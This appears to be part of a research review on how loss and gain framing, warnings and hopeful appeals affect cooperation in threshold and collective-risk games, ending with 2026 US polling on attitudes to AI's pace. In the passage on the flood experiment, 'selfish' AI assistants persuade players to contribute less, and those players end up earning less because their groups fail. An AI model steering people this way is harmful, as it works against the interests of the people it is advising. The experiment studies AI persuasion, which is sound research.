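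The experiments by Spiller and Bolle and by Kotani and colleagues found no significant differences, but cooperation was higher in the gain version in all eight of their comparisons, by one to seven points. These comparisons are not independent, because the same people played all four thresholds in Spiller and Bolle's experiment. Still, the results are compatible with a small advantage for the gain frame that neither team had enough participants to detect.

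The evidence gives little reason to expect a loss frame to raise cooperation in threshold games generally. It might help when most or all of the group must contribute, but that prediction rests on one experiment, in which the costs, the total earnings and the way contributing was described may all have affected the result.

### How close are these games to a collective-risk dilemma?

None of the experiments in the table used the full collective-risk game, in which players risk losing whatever they have kept if the group fails. In these experiments, the consequences of failure were certain, and the amount at stake did not depend on how much a player had kept.

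In Child's thesis, 309 students in Cape Town played a linear public goods game in groups of three, with 20 ordinary rounds followed by ten with a threshold. Over those ten rounds, each group had to contribute at least 450 of its 600 tokens. In the gain version, each member won 300 tokens if the group succeeded. In the loss version, each member received 300 extra tokens that she could not contribute, and lost 300 if the group failed. In the risky-loss version, failure carried a 50 percent chance of the same loss.

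Child tested whether early warning of the threshold would help. Before round 11, about half of the groups in each version learned that the threshold would apply from round 21. In the loss version, this announcement raised contributions during rounds 11 to 20 by an estimated 4.7 tokens per player per round, out of a possible 20. It also made groups more likely to reach the threshold once it applied. In the gain version, the announcement had no effect in rounds 11 to 20 and a negative effect once the threshold applied. In the risky-loss version, it had no significant effect in either period.

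These results suggest that advance notice of a danger may be more useful when people expect a loss. But Child compared groups with and without the announcement within each version, which does not show whether groups were more successful in the gain version or the loss version. Each condition had only 15 to 19 groups, and the regressions treated members of the same group as independent, which probably made the estimates look more precise than they were.

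The announcement may have had no effect in the risky-loss version because groups had nothing to gain on average from reaching the threshold, as in the 50 percent condition of the 2008 climate game. An equal share of the target was 150 tokens per player. When failure was certain to cost each player 300 tokens, paying this share left them 150 tokens better off. When the probability of loss was 50 percent, failure cost 150 tokens on average, the same as an equal share. Adding the risk halved the expected loss as well as making the loss uncertain, so Child's results cannot show which change made the announcement ineffective.

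Experimenters could test framing in the original 2008 collective-risk game without changing the stakes. In the 90 percent condition, for example, they could describe the money each player keeps as a bonus she might win. She would receive it for certain if the group reached the target, and with a 10 percent chance if it did not. A player who had kept €20 would then receive €20 after success and €2 on average after failure, as in the loss version.

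Such a test would have to be much larger than most of the experiments described here. If half of the groups succeeded in one version and 70 percent in the other, researchers would need about 93 groups in each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With six players per group, that is more than 1,100 people.

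## Why does a loss frame raise cooperation in some experiments and lower it in others?

No single theory explains all the results. Prospect theory predicts that a loss frame will raise contributions, especially when a group needs several contributors, which fits much of the Alicante experiment but few of the others. Impulse balance theory describes how people adjust after seeing which choice would have paid better. It can explain why cooperation declined under a loss frame in groups that stayed together, but not the difference between frames in Cambodia, where people decided only once. In both Alicante and Cambodia, the frame also changed what people expected of one another, which may be why it had opposite effects in the two places.

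### The highest cost worth paying

In the Alicante experiment, each student's cost was equally likely to be any amount up to 55 pesetas, and success was worth 50. Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues assume that a student contributes if her cost is below a certain cutoff. If she cares only about her average earnings,

cutoff = 50 × q

where q is the probability that she is pivotal. With an even chance of being pivotal, she would pay up to 25 pesetas.

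In equilibrium, everyone uses the same cutoff, and q has to match the behavior that cutoff produces. When one contributor is enough, the cutoff is about 20 pesetas. About 37 percent of students draw a lower cost and contribute, so the probability that neither of the other two contributes is about 40 percent, and 40 percent of 50 pesetas is 20. The cutoff is the same in the gain and loss versions because it depends only on final earnings.

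Loss aversion makes the versions differ, as in the earlier three-player example. With the same simplifications and λ at 2, suppose all three students' contributions are needed and one student thinks there is an even chance that both others will contribute. In the gain version, she either gains 50 − c or loses c if she pays c. The loss counts double, so her cutoff falls to about 17 pesetas.

In the loss version, she counts the 50 pesetas as already hers. She loses either nothing or 50 if she contributes, and 50 − c for certain if she refuses. λ drops out again, and the cutoff returns to 25.

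The loss frame also raises the cutoff when one contributor is enough. A student can then secure the good alone, so she doesn't risk wasting her contribution if others hold back. Suppose there is an even chance that at least one of the others will contribute. In the gain version, she compares a sure gain of 50 − c with an even chance of gaining 50, and her cutoff is 25 pesetas. In the loss version, contributing leaves her where she started, while refusing gives her an even chance of gaining c or losing 50 − c. Because the possible loss counts double, her cutoff rises to 33 pesetas.

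With the odds of being pivotal held fixed, the new reference point raises the cutoff by about eight pesetas, whether the group needs one contributor or all three. But those odds change when everyone becomes more willing to pay. Each student becomes less likely to be pivotal when one contributor is enough, which cancels part of the increase, and more likely when all three must contribute, which adds to it. A loss frame should therefore help most when the group needs many contributors.

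The full model also includes decision weights. The table shows its predictions with λ at 2, next to the gap that the researchers observed.

| Contributors needed | Predicted contribution rate, gain version | Predicted contribution rate, loss version | Observed gap (loss minus gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 46 percent | 48 percent | −8 points |
| 2 of 3 | 13 percent | 34 percent | +6 points |
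| 3 of 3 | 0 percent | 27 percent | +27 points |

### Where the prediction failed

The model correctly predicts that the advantage of the loss frame grows with the number of contributors needed. When one contributor is enough, it wrongly predicts that people will contribute more often in the loss version than in the gain version, although with a λ of 1.25 it would predict the reverse, 46 percent in the gain version and 42 percent in the loss version. It also predicts that people will contribute less often as the group needs more contributors, but in the loss version they contributed about twice as often when all three had to contribute as when one was enough.

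When all three students had to contribute, the model predicted the gap between the two versions almost exactly, but students in both versions contributed about 31 percentage points more often than predicted. The prediction also depends heavily on the decision weights. If 27 percent of students contribute, the probability that both of a student's partners do is about 7 percent. To contribute as often as the model predicts, the student would have to act as if that probability were about 30 percent. With two other published estimates of the weights, predicted contributions fall to zero in both versions.

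Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues also estimated the parameters from their own data. They found a λ of about 1.3 and decision weights with the opposite of the usual shape, meaning that students gave small probabilities too little weight. With these values, the model predicts a gap of about one point when one contributor is enough and four points when two are. It predicts no contributions when everyone must contribute, so it fails in the case where the observed gap was widest. The estimates are rough because students reported only whether they expected zero, one or two others to contribute, and the researchers had to convert these answers into probabilities.

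Another result from the experiment supports the role of reference points. An extra 16 pesetas of cost reduced the odds of contributing by about 70 percent in the gain version and 53 percent in the loss version. This makes sense if paying felt like a loss in the gain version and like passing up a gain in the loss version.

The larger difficulty is that prospect theory can predict almost any result, depending on the reference point. Feige (2016), in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, assumes that players in both versions measure gains and losses from what they would have if they gave nothing and the group failed. Loss aversion then lowers groups' success rate equally in both versions. In the earlier example with three players, a target of 15 and a reward of 10, Feige's formula gives a success rate of 29 percent without loss aversion. The rate falls to 23 percent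 if players care as much about gains and losses as about money itself, and weigh losses twice as heavily as gains.

The experiments in which players took money from the group raise the same problem. If players in the loss version take zero as their reference point, they see only gains, so loss aversion doesn't discourage them and they should cooperate more than in the gain version, but they cooperated less. Cartwright and colleagues note that a different reference point, the full value of the prize, would predict this result, but they consider that choice too ad hoc. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to measure the reference points instead of inferring them from the instructions.

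### When paying feels like the loss

A warning about a catastrophe often asks people to give up one thing they have in order to protect another. Both the sacrifice and the catastrophe may then feel like losses, whereas in the Alicante loss version the cost was a forgone gain.

The model of Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues covers this case too. Suppose two of three players must contribute, λ is 2 and people weigh probabilities accurately. If the shared good is a gain and the cost is a loss, nobody contributes in equilibrium. If missing the good and bearing the cost are both losses, 45 percent contribute, the same as for people without loss aversion. If missing the good is a loss and the cost is only a forgone gain, 53 percent contribute. In this example, describing the danger as a loss raises contributions substantially even if the cost also feels like a loss. When only one contributor is needed,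 however, by the same calculation the loss frame has no advantage over the gain frame if the cost also feels like a loss.

Loss aversion can reduce contributions to preventing a catastrophe. In *Climate Change Risk, and Human Behavior*, Dhami, Hajimoladarvish and Mamidi (2023) gave students at four Indian universities 100 rupees each and let them support a "green fund". Some chose their own contributions, while others voted on a tax rate for their group. Each student was due another payment weeks later, usually of 200 rupees, but would lose all of it if a simulated climate catastrophe occurred. The probability of catastrophe fell from 100 percent if nobody gave anything to zero if everyone gave everything.

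In this game, loss aversion discourages giving by making it more painful to give up a rupee now, but it also encourages giving by making it more painful to lose the later payment. At typical levels of giving, an extra rupee lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 0.13 percentage points, which saved the giver an average of 0.26 rupees of a 200-rupee payment, or about 0.23 after adjusting for the delay. Because the immediate loss of one rupee was more than four times as large, Dhami and colleagues predicted that more loss-averse students would give less.

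They measured each student's loss aversion (λ) with a separate set of lotteries. Among 405 students, contributions were about 1.5 rupees lower for each additional point of λ. In a second experiment, with 66 students and delays of up to a year, the difference was 3.6 rupees per point. The first effect is small, since a student with a λ of 2 would give only 1.5 rupees less than one with no loss aversion (λ = 1). It is also a correlation, and no group read a gain version.

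The green fund had no threshold, so no single rupee could prevent the catastrophe. In a threshold game, a pivotal player who pays 5 to avoid a certain loss of 10 saves twice what she gives up. Loss aversion should then strengthen her reason to pay, by the reasoning of Dhami and colleagues. Loss aversion may therefore raise or lower cooperation depending on how much people think their own contribution will achieve.

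### Learning from what would have paid better

Impulse balance theory assumes that after each round, players tend to move toward the choice that would have earned them more. It does not use reference points. Cartwright and colleagues apply it to the payoffs from the 1998 experiment by Sonnemans and colleagues, in which three of five players had to contribute a stake of 60 cents to win a prize of 185 cents each. Three experiences give a player a reason to change her choice.

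| Experience | What happened | Better choice in hindsight | Amount missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted contribution | She contributed, but the group fell short | Keep the stake | 60 |
| Lost opportunity | She kept her stake, and the group was one contributor short | Contribute | 125 |
| Overcontribution | She contributed, but the group would have succeeded without her | Keep the stake | 60 |

The strength of each impulse depends on how much she missed and how often the experience occurs. Let p be the probability that each player contributes. The probability that exactly two of the other four do so, which makes her pivotal, is

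Q = 6 × p² × (1 − p)²

The average impulses are then

toward contributing: (1 − p) × Q × 125

toward keeping: p × (1 − Q) × 60

If the two impulses counted equally, they would balance in both versions when 55 percent of players contributed. But the theory gives an impulse more weight when it points toward the action described in the instructions. That action is contributing in the gain version and taking money in the loss version. The opposite impulse has a weight of w, which earlier studies put between about 0.25 and 1. The equilibrium conditions are therefore

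gain version: (1 − p) × Q × 125 = w × p × (1 − Q) × 60

loss version: w × (1 − p) × Q × 125 = p × (1 − Q) × 60

Suppose w is 0.5. In the gain version, the impulses balance at a contribution rate of about 65 percent, where a player is pivotal about 31 percent of the time. The average impulse toward contributing is 0.35 × 0.31 × 125, or about 13.6. The impulse toward keeping is 0.65 × 0.69 × 60, or about 27, and multiplying by w reduces it to about 13.5. Groups in this equilibrium succeed 77 percent of the time. There is also an equilibrium in which no one contributes, but a group drifts toward it only if its contribution rate falls below about 5 percent.

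In the loss version, the only equilibrium is a contribution rate of zero. Before halving, the impulse to contribute is at most 1.76 times as strong as the impulse to keep the money, whatever the contribution rate. Halving it lowers that maximum to 0.88, so the impulse to take the money is always stronger.

The weight w concerns the direction in which a player wishes she had moved, so it differs from loss aversion, λ, which compares losses with gains from a reference point. The two can have opposite effects. In another form of the theory, developed by Selten and Chmura, wasted contributions count double because the player ends up with less than the stake she began with. With Sonnemans's payoffs, that form predicts that nobody will contribute in the gain version, but players there cooperated about half the time.

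Cartwright and colleagues tested the theory in their own experiment, with prizes of 13 and 31 tokens. With w at 0.5, the theory predicted contribution rates of 57 and 72 percent in the gain version, and the actual rates were 56 and 73 percent. In the loss version, it predicted 55 percent for the large prize, and the actual rate was 62 percent. For the small prize, it predicted no contributions, but players contributed 41 percent of the time.

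To explain this, Cartwright and colleagues suggest that w may be about 0.5 in the gain version and about 1 in the loss version. People may enjoy contributing without feeling any special urge to take. But under the theory's equilibrium condition, zero is still the only equilibrium with the small prize when w is exactly 1. A stable rate of 41 percent requires a w of about 1.1, so players in the loss version would have had to feel a slightly stronger pull toward cooperating than toward taking.

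The evidence on individual choices is also mixed. Players who had just missed an opportunity were more likely to start contributing in the gain version, as the theory predicts, but the frame had no significant effect on how often contributors stopped. Sonnemans and colleagues found that players were least satisfied after a lost opportunity in the gain version and after a wasted contribution in the loss version, which would explain why the impulses differ. But when Cartwright and colleagues asked a similar question, players in both versions expected to be least satisfied after a wasted contribution.

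The theory depends on learning, so it fits the experiments with fixed groups best and does not apply to the single decision in Cambodia. It also cannot explain why students in Alicante contributed more in the loss version when the group needed two or three contributors, because it predicts that a loss frame can only lower cooperation or leave it unchanged as long as w is below 1.

### What people expect of one another

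A frame may also affect cooperation by changing what people expect others to do. In Cambodia, the researchers asked participants to guess how many notes their two partners would put into the group fund, and paid 1,000 riel for a correct guess. Participants expected an average of 5.4 notes in the gain version and 7.0 in the loss version. Partners actually gave about 1.4 notes more than expected in the gain version and about 1.1 fewer in the loss version. *Coordinating on good and bad outcomes in threshold games* suggests that the possibility of a collective loss creates a sense of urgency, which leads people to expect more from others.

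These expectations could explain why players gave less in the loss version. The group needed nine notes, so a player who thought her partners would give seven had to add only two, and one who expected nine could keep everything. Given what players said they expected, the contribution that would have earned them the most averaged 2.8 notes in the gain version and 1.3 in the loss version. They gave more than that in both versions, but in the loss version the extra was not enough to make up for how much they expected from their partners.

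However, beliefs probably explain only part of the gap. At any level of expectation, participants still contributed more in the gain version. Contributions were also highest among those who expected about six notes from their partners, and the average expectation was close to six in both versions.

The difference in beliefs may come partly from how the researchers asked about them. In the gain version, participants guessed how much their partners would give to the group, and in the loss version, how much their partners would keep. The average answers were similar, at 5.4 notes given and 5.0 notes kept, and the most common answer in both was three, which was also each player's equal share of the target. If some participants just named a familiar number, the researchers would have recorded low expectations of giving in the gain version and high ones in the loss version.

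In Alicante, students' beliefs differed most between the gain and loss versions when the group needed all three members to contribute. Right after choosing, students guessed how many of their partners had contributed, and earned five pesetas for a correct answer. In the loss version, 55 percent thought that both partners had contributed, which would make their own contribution pivotal, compared with 29 percent in the gain version. When the group needed one or two contributors, the share who thought their own contribution was pivotal was about the same in both versions.

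In a regression that accounted for costs and other differences, students who felt pivotal had an estimated 43 percent probability of contributing, compared with 10 percent for those who didn't. Feeling pivotal may have led students to contribute, but they stated their beliefs afterwards, so some may have chosen a guess that justified their decision. Beliefs also don't explain the whole gap between the loss and gain versions. When success required everyone to contribute, the regression implies that a student with an average cost and the same belief had roughly three to four times the odds of contributing in the loss version as in the gain version.

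If the reported beliefs are accurate, expecting others to contribute more had opposite effects in the two experiments because the groups had different requirements for success. In Cambodia, generous partners could make up for a player who gave little, so players who expected more from others had a reason to give less. When all three students in Alicante had to contribute, nobody could make up for a missing contribution, so expecting the others to contribute was a reason to do the same. This account doesn't explain the Alicante result when one contributor was enough. Those students expected slightly less of others in the loss version, which should have encouraged them to contribute, but they contributed less.

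In linear games, the frame seems to shift beliefs the other way. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2011) found that players expected others to contribute more when the game was framed as providing a public good, according to the review in *Coordinating on good and bad outcomes in threshold games*. The frame affected beliefs more than contributions. Many people in linear games match what they expect others to give, so lower expectations under a negative frame would reduce cooperation, as in Andreoni's experiment.

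A prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues tests the role of beliefs more cleanly. They called the game either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports that the name affected cooperation when both players chose at the same time, but not when they chose in turn. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the name had changed what people expected of others, but not how much they cared about them. Loss framing may not work the same way.

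### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The three explanations predict that a loss frame will work under different conditions.

| Explanation | When a loss frame should raise cooperation | When it should lower cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | Several people must contribute, and they see the shared good as already theirs | One contributor is enough, and loss aversion is weak |
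| Impulse balance theory | Never, if w is below 1 | Players describe their choice as taking and can learn over many rounds, especially when the prize is small |
| Beliefs | People expect more of others, and nobody can replace a missing contribution | People expect more of others who can replace their contribution, or expect less and follow suit |

An experimenter could separate them by fixing what players believe without removing the risk. Suppose that a group succeeds only if all three members contribute, success is worth 50 to each, and contributing costs 20. The experimenter tells each new player that her two partners come from a pool of earlier pairs, and that both members contributed in exactly half of those pairs. The partners are real people who will earn money if the group succeeds, so she still has a reason to care about them. She decides once, and everyone in both versions knows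 there is a one-half chance that her contribution will determine whether the group succeeds.

If the loss-aversion coefficient λ is 2, prospect theory predicts that she will contribute in the loss version, where her cutoff is at least 25, but not in the gain version, where it is about 17. If frames affect choices only by changing beliefs about others, she should make the same choice in both versions. Impulse balance theory also predicts no difference, because she has no earlier round to learn from.

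The experimenter could then change one feature at a time. Some players would not learn how often earlier pairs had contributed. If the gap between the gain and loss versions were larger among them, that would suggest the frame had changed their beliefs. Others would play many rounds in fixed groups, where impulse balance theory predicts a gap will develop gradually. In both versions, half of the players would choose whether to give money and half whether to take it. If cooperation fell whenever players took money, even when the instructions described a gain, then the act of taking would matter more than the loss.

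The single-decision part would need fewer people than a test with whole groups, because each new player's choice is independent of the others. About 170 people in each version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the contribution rate from 50 to 65 percent.

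## Do warnings raise contributions more than hopeful appeals do?

In the largest direct comparison, a reproachful appeal about a crisis raised contributions about as much as an encouraging one. In other experiments, warnings made people more willing to share information, donate money and say that others should act. Warnings raised contributions less reliably when the result depended on what the rest of the group did. All of these messages were about climate change, pollution or an invented danger, not AI.

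### One appeal in two tones

In earlier research, negative appeals had done better at encouraging blood donation and charitable giving, but people had often cooperated less when experimenters described a whole game in terms of harm. In *Public Appeals and Collective Crisis Mitigation*, Haan, Heursen and colleagues (2025) tested negative and hopeful appeals with 2,380 Americans in groups of 100. Each person could contribute up to $2 and had another $6 in an account that a crisis was certain to damage. Every dollar contributed saved 1.2 cents for each member, or $1.20 for the whole group.

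This was a linear public goods game, so each person earned the most by keeping everything. Even if everyone gave everything, each person would earn only 40 cents more than if nobody gave.

Participants decided once how much to contribute, after hearing the instructions in the recorded voice of a fictional group leader called James. A third heard only the instructions. Another third heard James ask them to be generous and say that everyone would profit more if they contributed more. The rest heard him tell them not to be selfish and say that everyone would lose more if they contributed less.

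People gave $0.98 on average without an appeal and $1.18 with one. That 20-cent increase is almost as large as the 23-cent gap between more and less altruistic people in the group that heard no appeal. The positive appeal raised contributions by 1.8 cents more than the negative one, but this difference was not statistically significant (95 percent interval −5.3 to 8.9 cents). Tone made a significant difference in only one of the subgroups that the researchers examined, which they defined by characteristics such as age, gender, income and politics.

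Haan and colleagues conclude that they can rule out even very modest differences between the tones. That is reasonable when differences are compared with the $2 each person could give. But a difference of 8.9 cents would be nearly half of the appeal's total effect, so the hopeful version could still have a useful advantage. The interval does exclude a gap as large as the one in Andreoni's experiment, where harm wording lowered first-round contributions by about 20 percent of what players had.

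The results may differ partly because Andreoni changed the description of the game, while everyone in this experiment read the same instructions about a crisis. Even the people who heard the positive appeal already saw the outcome as a loss to prevent. The experiment therefore compares two tones within a loss frame, and doesn't show how people would have responded if the whole situation had been described as an opportunity.

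The negative appeal also combined a warning that everyone will lose with a reproach for letting the group down. One could motivate people while the other annoys them, but Haan and colleagues did not test the two separately.

The researchers also tested whether a more severe crisis would favour the negative appeal. If nobody contributed, the crisis destroyed 50 percent of the second account in some groups and 90 percent in others, but each contribution prevented the same amount of damage in both. Without an appeal, people gave $0.99 in the milder crisis and $0.96 in the more severe one. In the severe crisis, people gave 2 cents more after the negative appeal than after the positive one, while in the mild crisis they gave about 6 cents more after the positive appeal. The researchers had predicted this pattern, but it could easily be due to chance. This was also a weak test, because participants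 found the severe crisis only slightly more threatening.

### What officials expected

Haan and colleagues also described the experiment to 88 employees of German federal and state ministries, told them how much Americans had given without an appeal, and asked them to predict the other two averages.

| | No appeal | Positive appeal | Negative appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average contribution | $0.98 | $1.19 | $1.17 |
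| Officials' average prediction | Already told | $1.23 | $0.91 |

The officials predicted the effect of the positive appeal almost correctly, but they expected the negative one to have no effect or even reduce contributions. Experience did not make their predictions more accurate. About three quarters of them dealt with public communication more than once a month, and the 33 who rated themselves most experienced predicted $0.90 for the negative appeal.

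These officials were not a representative sample, because the researchers recruited them through personal contacts. They also earned nothing for accuracy and were predicting the behaviour of people in another country. Still, if other officials share their view, they may avoid warnings that would work as well as encouragement. Haan and colleagues add that warnings may also attract more attention, since other research has found that negative wording leads people to read more online news. Their experiment could not measure this, because everyone had to listen to the appeal.

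### Hearing from a leader and from one another

An appeal could work by changing what people expect of others. After deciding, participants in the American experiment guessed how much the average member of their group had given. Once the researchers accounted for these guesses, the effect of an appeal fell from about 20 cents to about 7. But people who give more may assume that others do too. Also, if the appeals worked mainly by changing expectations, they should have had a larger effect on participants who said they would match others' contributions, but these participants responded no more strongly than anyone else.

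The emotional effect of the words does not seem to explain the increase either. People who thought James sounded more positive gave more, whichever appeal they had heard. Haan and colleagues suggest that some people like clear guidance, so they enjoy hearing it and act on it. People who already planned to give may also have been happier to hear someone ask them to.

In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), Wang, Jusup and colleagues had 351 students in Kunming play a collective-risk game with a 50 percent chance of loss. In about half the groups, players answered up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target and whether they wanted the group to invest more. They then saw the majority's answers.

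Communication raised success rates from just over 50 percent to more than 90 percent in groups of three, and from a little over 30 percent to 60 percent in groups of seven. In groups of 11, the rate rose only from about 10 percent to about 20 percent, which is roughly one extra success because each condition had eight groups. Groups that could not communicate tended to give up once they fell behind, while those that could kept contributing and usually came close even when they failed. Wang and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the experiment with 126 people in northern China and 112 people from 33 countries.

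In their answers, generous players tended to say that the group would reach its target, but also that they were dissatisfied with its progress and wanted more investment. Players who gave little were less optimistic and more content with the group's progress. Since everyone answered the same questions, the experiment cannot show whether the optimism or the dissatisfaction helped more. Also, no group answered the questions without seeing the replies, so just thinking about the questions may have had some effect.

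Wang and colleagues also suggest that exaggerated fear may have helped. When they asked players whether their group "could lose everything" if it missed the target, 60.6 percent said yes, which they interpret as an overestimate of the 50 percent risk. But "yes" was correct for every player, since a 50 percent risk means the group could lose everything, so the figure is weak evidence of how large players thought the risk was.

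### How long does persuasion last?

People may respond to a message at first and then return to their earlier behaviour. In the flood experiment by Møller and colleagues, groups usually had five players and faced a new flood in each of five rounds. Except in the control groups, players first stated a contribution, then could change it after either reading a fixed message or chatting for at least 30 seconds with a "cooperative" or "selfish" AI assistant. A "personalised" assistant also adapted its arguments to whether a test had classified the player as cooperative or individualistic.

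| Condition | Targets met in five rounds | Average contribution (out of 10 tokens) | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The fixed message made almost no difference over the whole game. The cooperative assistants raised contributions and success in the first round, but their effect then faded, even though players talked to them again in every round. The selfish assistants had a larger, harmful effect that remained significant throughout the game. They were instructed to help players maximise their own earnings, but the players they advised earned 21 to 28 percent less than the control groups because their groups failed so often.

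Møller and colleagues see this as a worrying asymmetry, in which selfish behaviour is easier to entrench than cooperation. The experiment's design could explain some of this asymmetry. The control groups already met the target in 75 percent of rounds, so persuasion had much more room to lower the success rate than to raise it. Their members gave only 0.3 tokens more than the required average of six, so a small drop was enough to make a group fail. The selfish assistants also suggested bigger changes, usually giving two or three tokens less, while the cooperative ones suggested giving about one more.

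The experiment did not compare loss wording with gain wording. The fixed messages gave practical advice, such as aiming above the target to make up for people who gave too little. The personalised cooperative assistants appealed to duty and fairness when talking to cooperative players, but told individualistic players to protect their earnings from total loss. Individualistic players did give significantly more than similar players in the control groups, so warnings about personal losses may work on them. But the assistants also told these players that contributing was a smart strategy, and no group received a message about gains alone.

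The selfish assistants also used warnings. They were instructed to tell cooperative players that others would exploit their generosity and that contributing would cost them money. A message about loss can therefore discourage cooperation if the loss it describes is the contribution itself.

### Intentions, donations and cooperation

The best evidence for gloomy messages comes from what people say they will do. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 short exercises on 7,624 American adults. In four of them, participants imagined and wrote about either a bad future that climate action could have prevented or a good future that it had made possible. The person living in that future was either the participant or a fictional character.

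Imagining oneself in the bad future raised intentions to act more than any other exercise did. Imagining someone else in it also raised them, but imagining the good future had no significant effect, whether people pictured themselves or someone else. The researchers compared each exercise with a group that did none, and did not report a direct test of the bad future against the good one. The two futures also contained different events, so the study did not compare two descriptions of the same outcome.

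Participants who imagined themselves in the bad future became angrier and more afraid, and saw climate change as a greater risk. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised hope and determination as well as anger, and it increased intentions to act almost as much as imagining the bad future did. It also made people more willing to share news and petitions about climate change.

Stating an intention takes little effort, and people may not follow through. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries and included a task that required effort. At the end, participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for a tree to be planted for each page a participant completed.

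An intervention meant to provoke negative emotions raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 percent, more than any other intervention. But people who received it completed fewer pages of the tree-planting task than the control group. It also seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, so a message that gets people who are already convinced to speak up may put off some of those they hope to persuade.

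The gloomy message appeared to increase sharing and reduce tree planting, but its tone may not explain the reduction. Three other interventions also appeared to reduce tree planting, including a letter to a future generation and an invitation to work together with others. These four interventions took the longest to complete, so participants may have had less time or patience left for the task. When the researchers adjusted for time, five other interventions appeared to increase tree planting, although some of the negative effects remained. Without that adjustment, no intervention increased tree planting, while several strengthened beliefs or increased policy support or sharing.

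Capezzone, Conzo and colleagues (2026), in *We care, but delegate*, asked people in Italy to contribute to a goal that would fail unless others contributed too, which neither of these large experiments did. Participants first watched a video of about three and a half minutes on either natural disasters or migration caused by climate change, or a slightly shorter one on the movements of the Earth. They then played a collective-risk game.

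The first experiment involved 693 Italian adults and hypothetical money. Those who watched the disaster video did not contribute significantly more to the group's fund. They were more concerned about the environment, by almost 0.4 standard deviations, and gave more of the fund to an environmental project when asked how to divide it.

In the second experiment, 451 students in Turin made decisions with real money. The disaster video raised their donations to Greenpeace by about 0.24 standard deviations. When the probability of loss in the game was 90 percent, the video also raised the amount they thought people ought to contribute by 0.3 standard deviations, but they did not contribute more themselves or expect others to contribute more. At 10 percent risk, the video changed none of these things.

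So the warning did affect how much of their own money the students donated. Capezzone and colleagues think it failed in the game because the students feared that others would not contribute, and preferred to leave the problem to organisations. In support, they report that after the migration video, students who trusted institutions more donated more to Greenpeace than less trusting students did. Their expectations of other players also fell more during the game. The researchers also interpret a fall in the ratio of testosterone to cortisol as a sign of withdrawal, but the fall was only 0.02 standard deviations.

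A simpler explanation is that Greenpeace works on the problem in the video, so a student who has become more worried about climate change has a new reason to donate. The video did not change the risk in the game, which the researchers had fixed at 10 or 90 percent. James's appeals, by contrast, asked directly for contributions to the game people were about to play. A warning about a general danger may raise concern without giving people a reason to make the particular sacrifice that would reduce it. Since none of the Italian videos was hopeful, the experiments can't show whether encouragement would have worked better.

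### Protecting the group or oneself

A frightening message could also lead people to spend money on their own safety instead of the shared effort. Claise, Etner and colleagues (2022), in *Air pollution and hazard mitigation*, gave people that choice. In Paris, 168 adults played ten rounds in groups of four. Each round, they had 20 units of money and a 25 percent chance of an illness that would cost them 10. They could keep their money, spend it on protecting themselves, as if by wearing a mask, or spend it on reducing pollution for the whole group.

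Before the game, a third of the groups read about diseases caused by air pollution and saw photographs of them. Another third read about environmental damage, such as acid rain and heat waves. The rest read neither warning.

The environmental and health warnings both raised spending on reducing pollution, which was the shared effort. People spent an average of 5.9 units on it without a warning and about 8 after reading about environmental damage. The environmental warning also lowered spending on self-protection. The health warning did not significantly change self-protection in Claise and colleagues' analysis, although they write in their abstract that health warnings trigger it.

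These effects seem to have lasted longer than those of the cooperative AI assistants. In nine of the ten rounds, the share of people who spent nothing on reducing pollution was highest in the groups that had read no warning. But the statistical analysis of the 1,680 decisions does not appear to account for each person making ten of them and being able to react to three other people. The effects are therefore less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. No group read a hopeful message, so this experiment also shows only that a warning can work better than no message.

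The game was also a poor test of whether fear leads people to protect only themselves, because self-protection returned so little. Each unit spent on it lowered a player's risk of illness by 0.4 percentage points, which saved her 0.04 units on average. A unit spent on reducing pollution returned about 0.43 units to her and 1.7 to the group. Players still spent about 3 units per round on self-protection. If self-protection worked better, as it often does outside the laboratory, a warning might draw more money away from the shared effort.

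## How does the wording of AI risk messages change what the public will support?

Messages about AI can greatly change how dangerous or useful people think it is, but they seem to have less effect on which policies people support. Most Americans say that AI is developing too fast, but it is much less clear how many would give something up to slow it down. There is also little evidence on loss framing itself, because the main experiments compared messages that differed in topic, emotion or facts, rather than describing the same outcome as a loss in one message and a gain in another.

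A true comparison of loss and gain framing would keep the facts the same. Suppose a safety law would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent. In the loss version, people would read that the chance of a catastrophe will be 10 percent without the law, instead of 5. In the gain version, they would read that the chance of avoiding one will be 95 percent with the law, instead of 90.

### How many Americans want AI to slow down?

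In September 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 people with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly in February, and YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) found that 71 percent did in early May.

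The surveys differ more on the other answers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27 percent of people in the September survey thought the pace was about right, which accounts for nearly everyone who did not say it was too fast. In Pew's survey, 19 percent thought the pace was about right, 2 percent said that AI was advancing too slowly, and 16 percent were not sure. Letting people answer "not sure" may therefore draw them away from the other answers more than from "too quickly", although the surveys took place seven months apart.

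The gap between the parties also varies between polls. AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In YouGov's late-May poll, the figures were much closer, at 71 and 66 percent.

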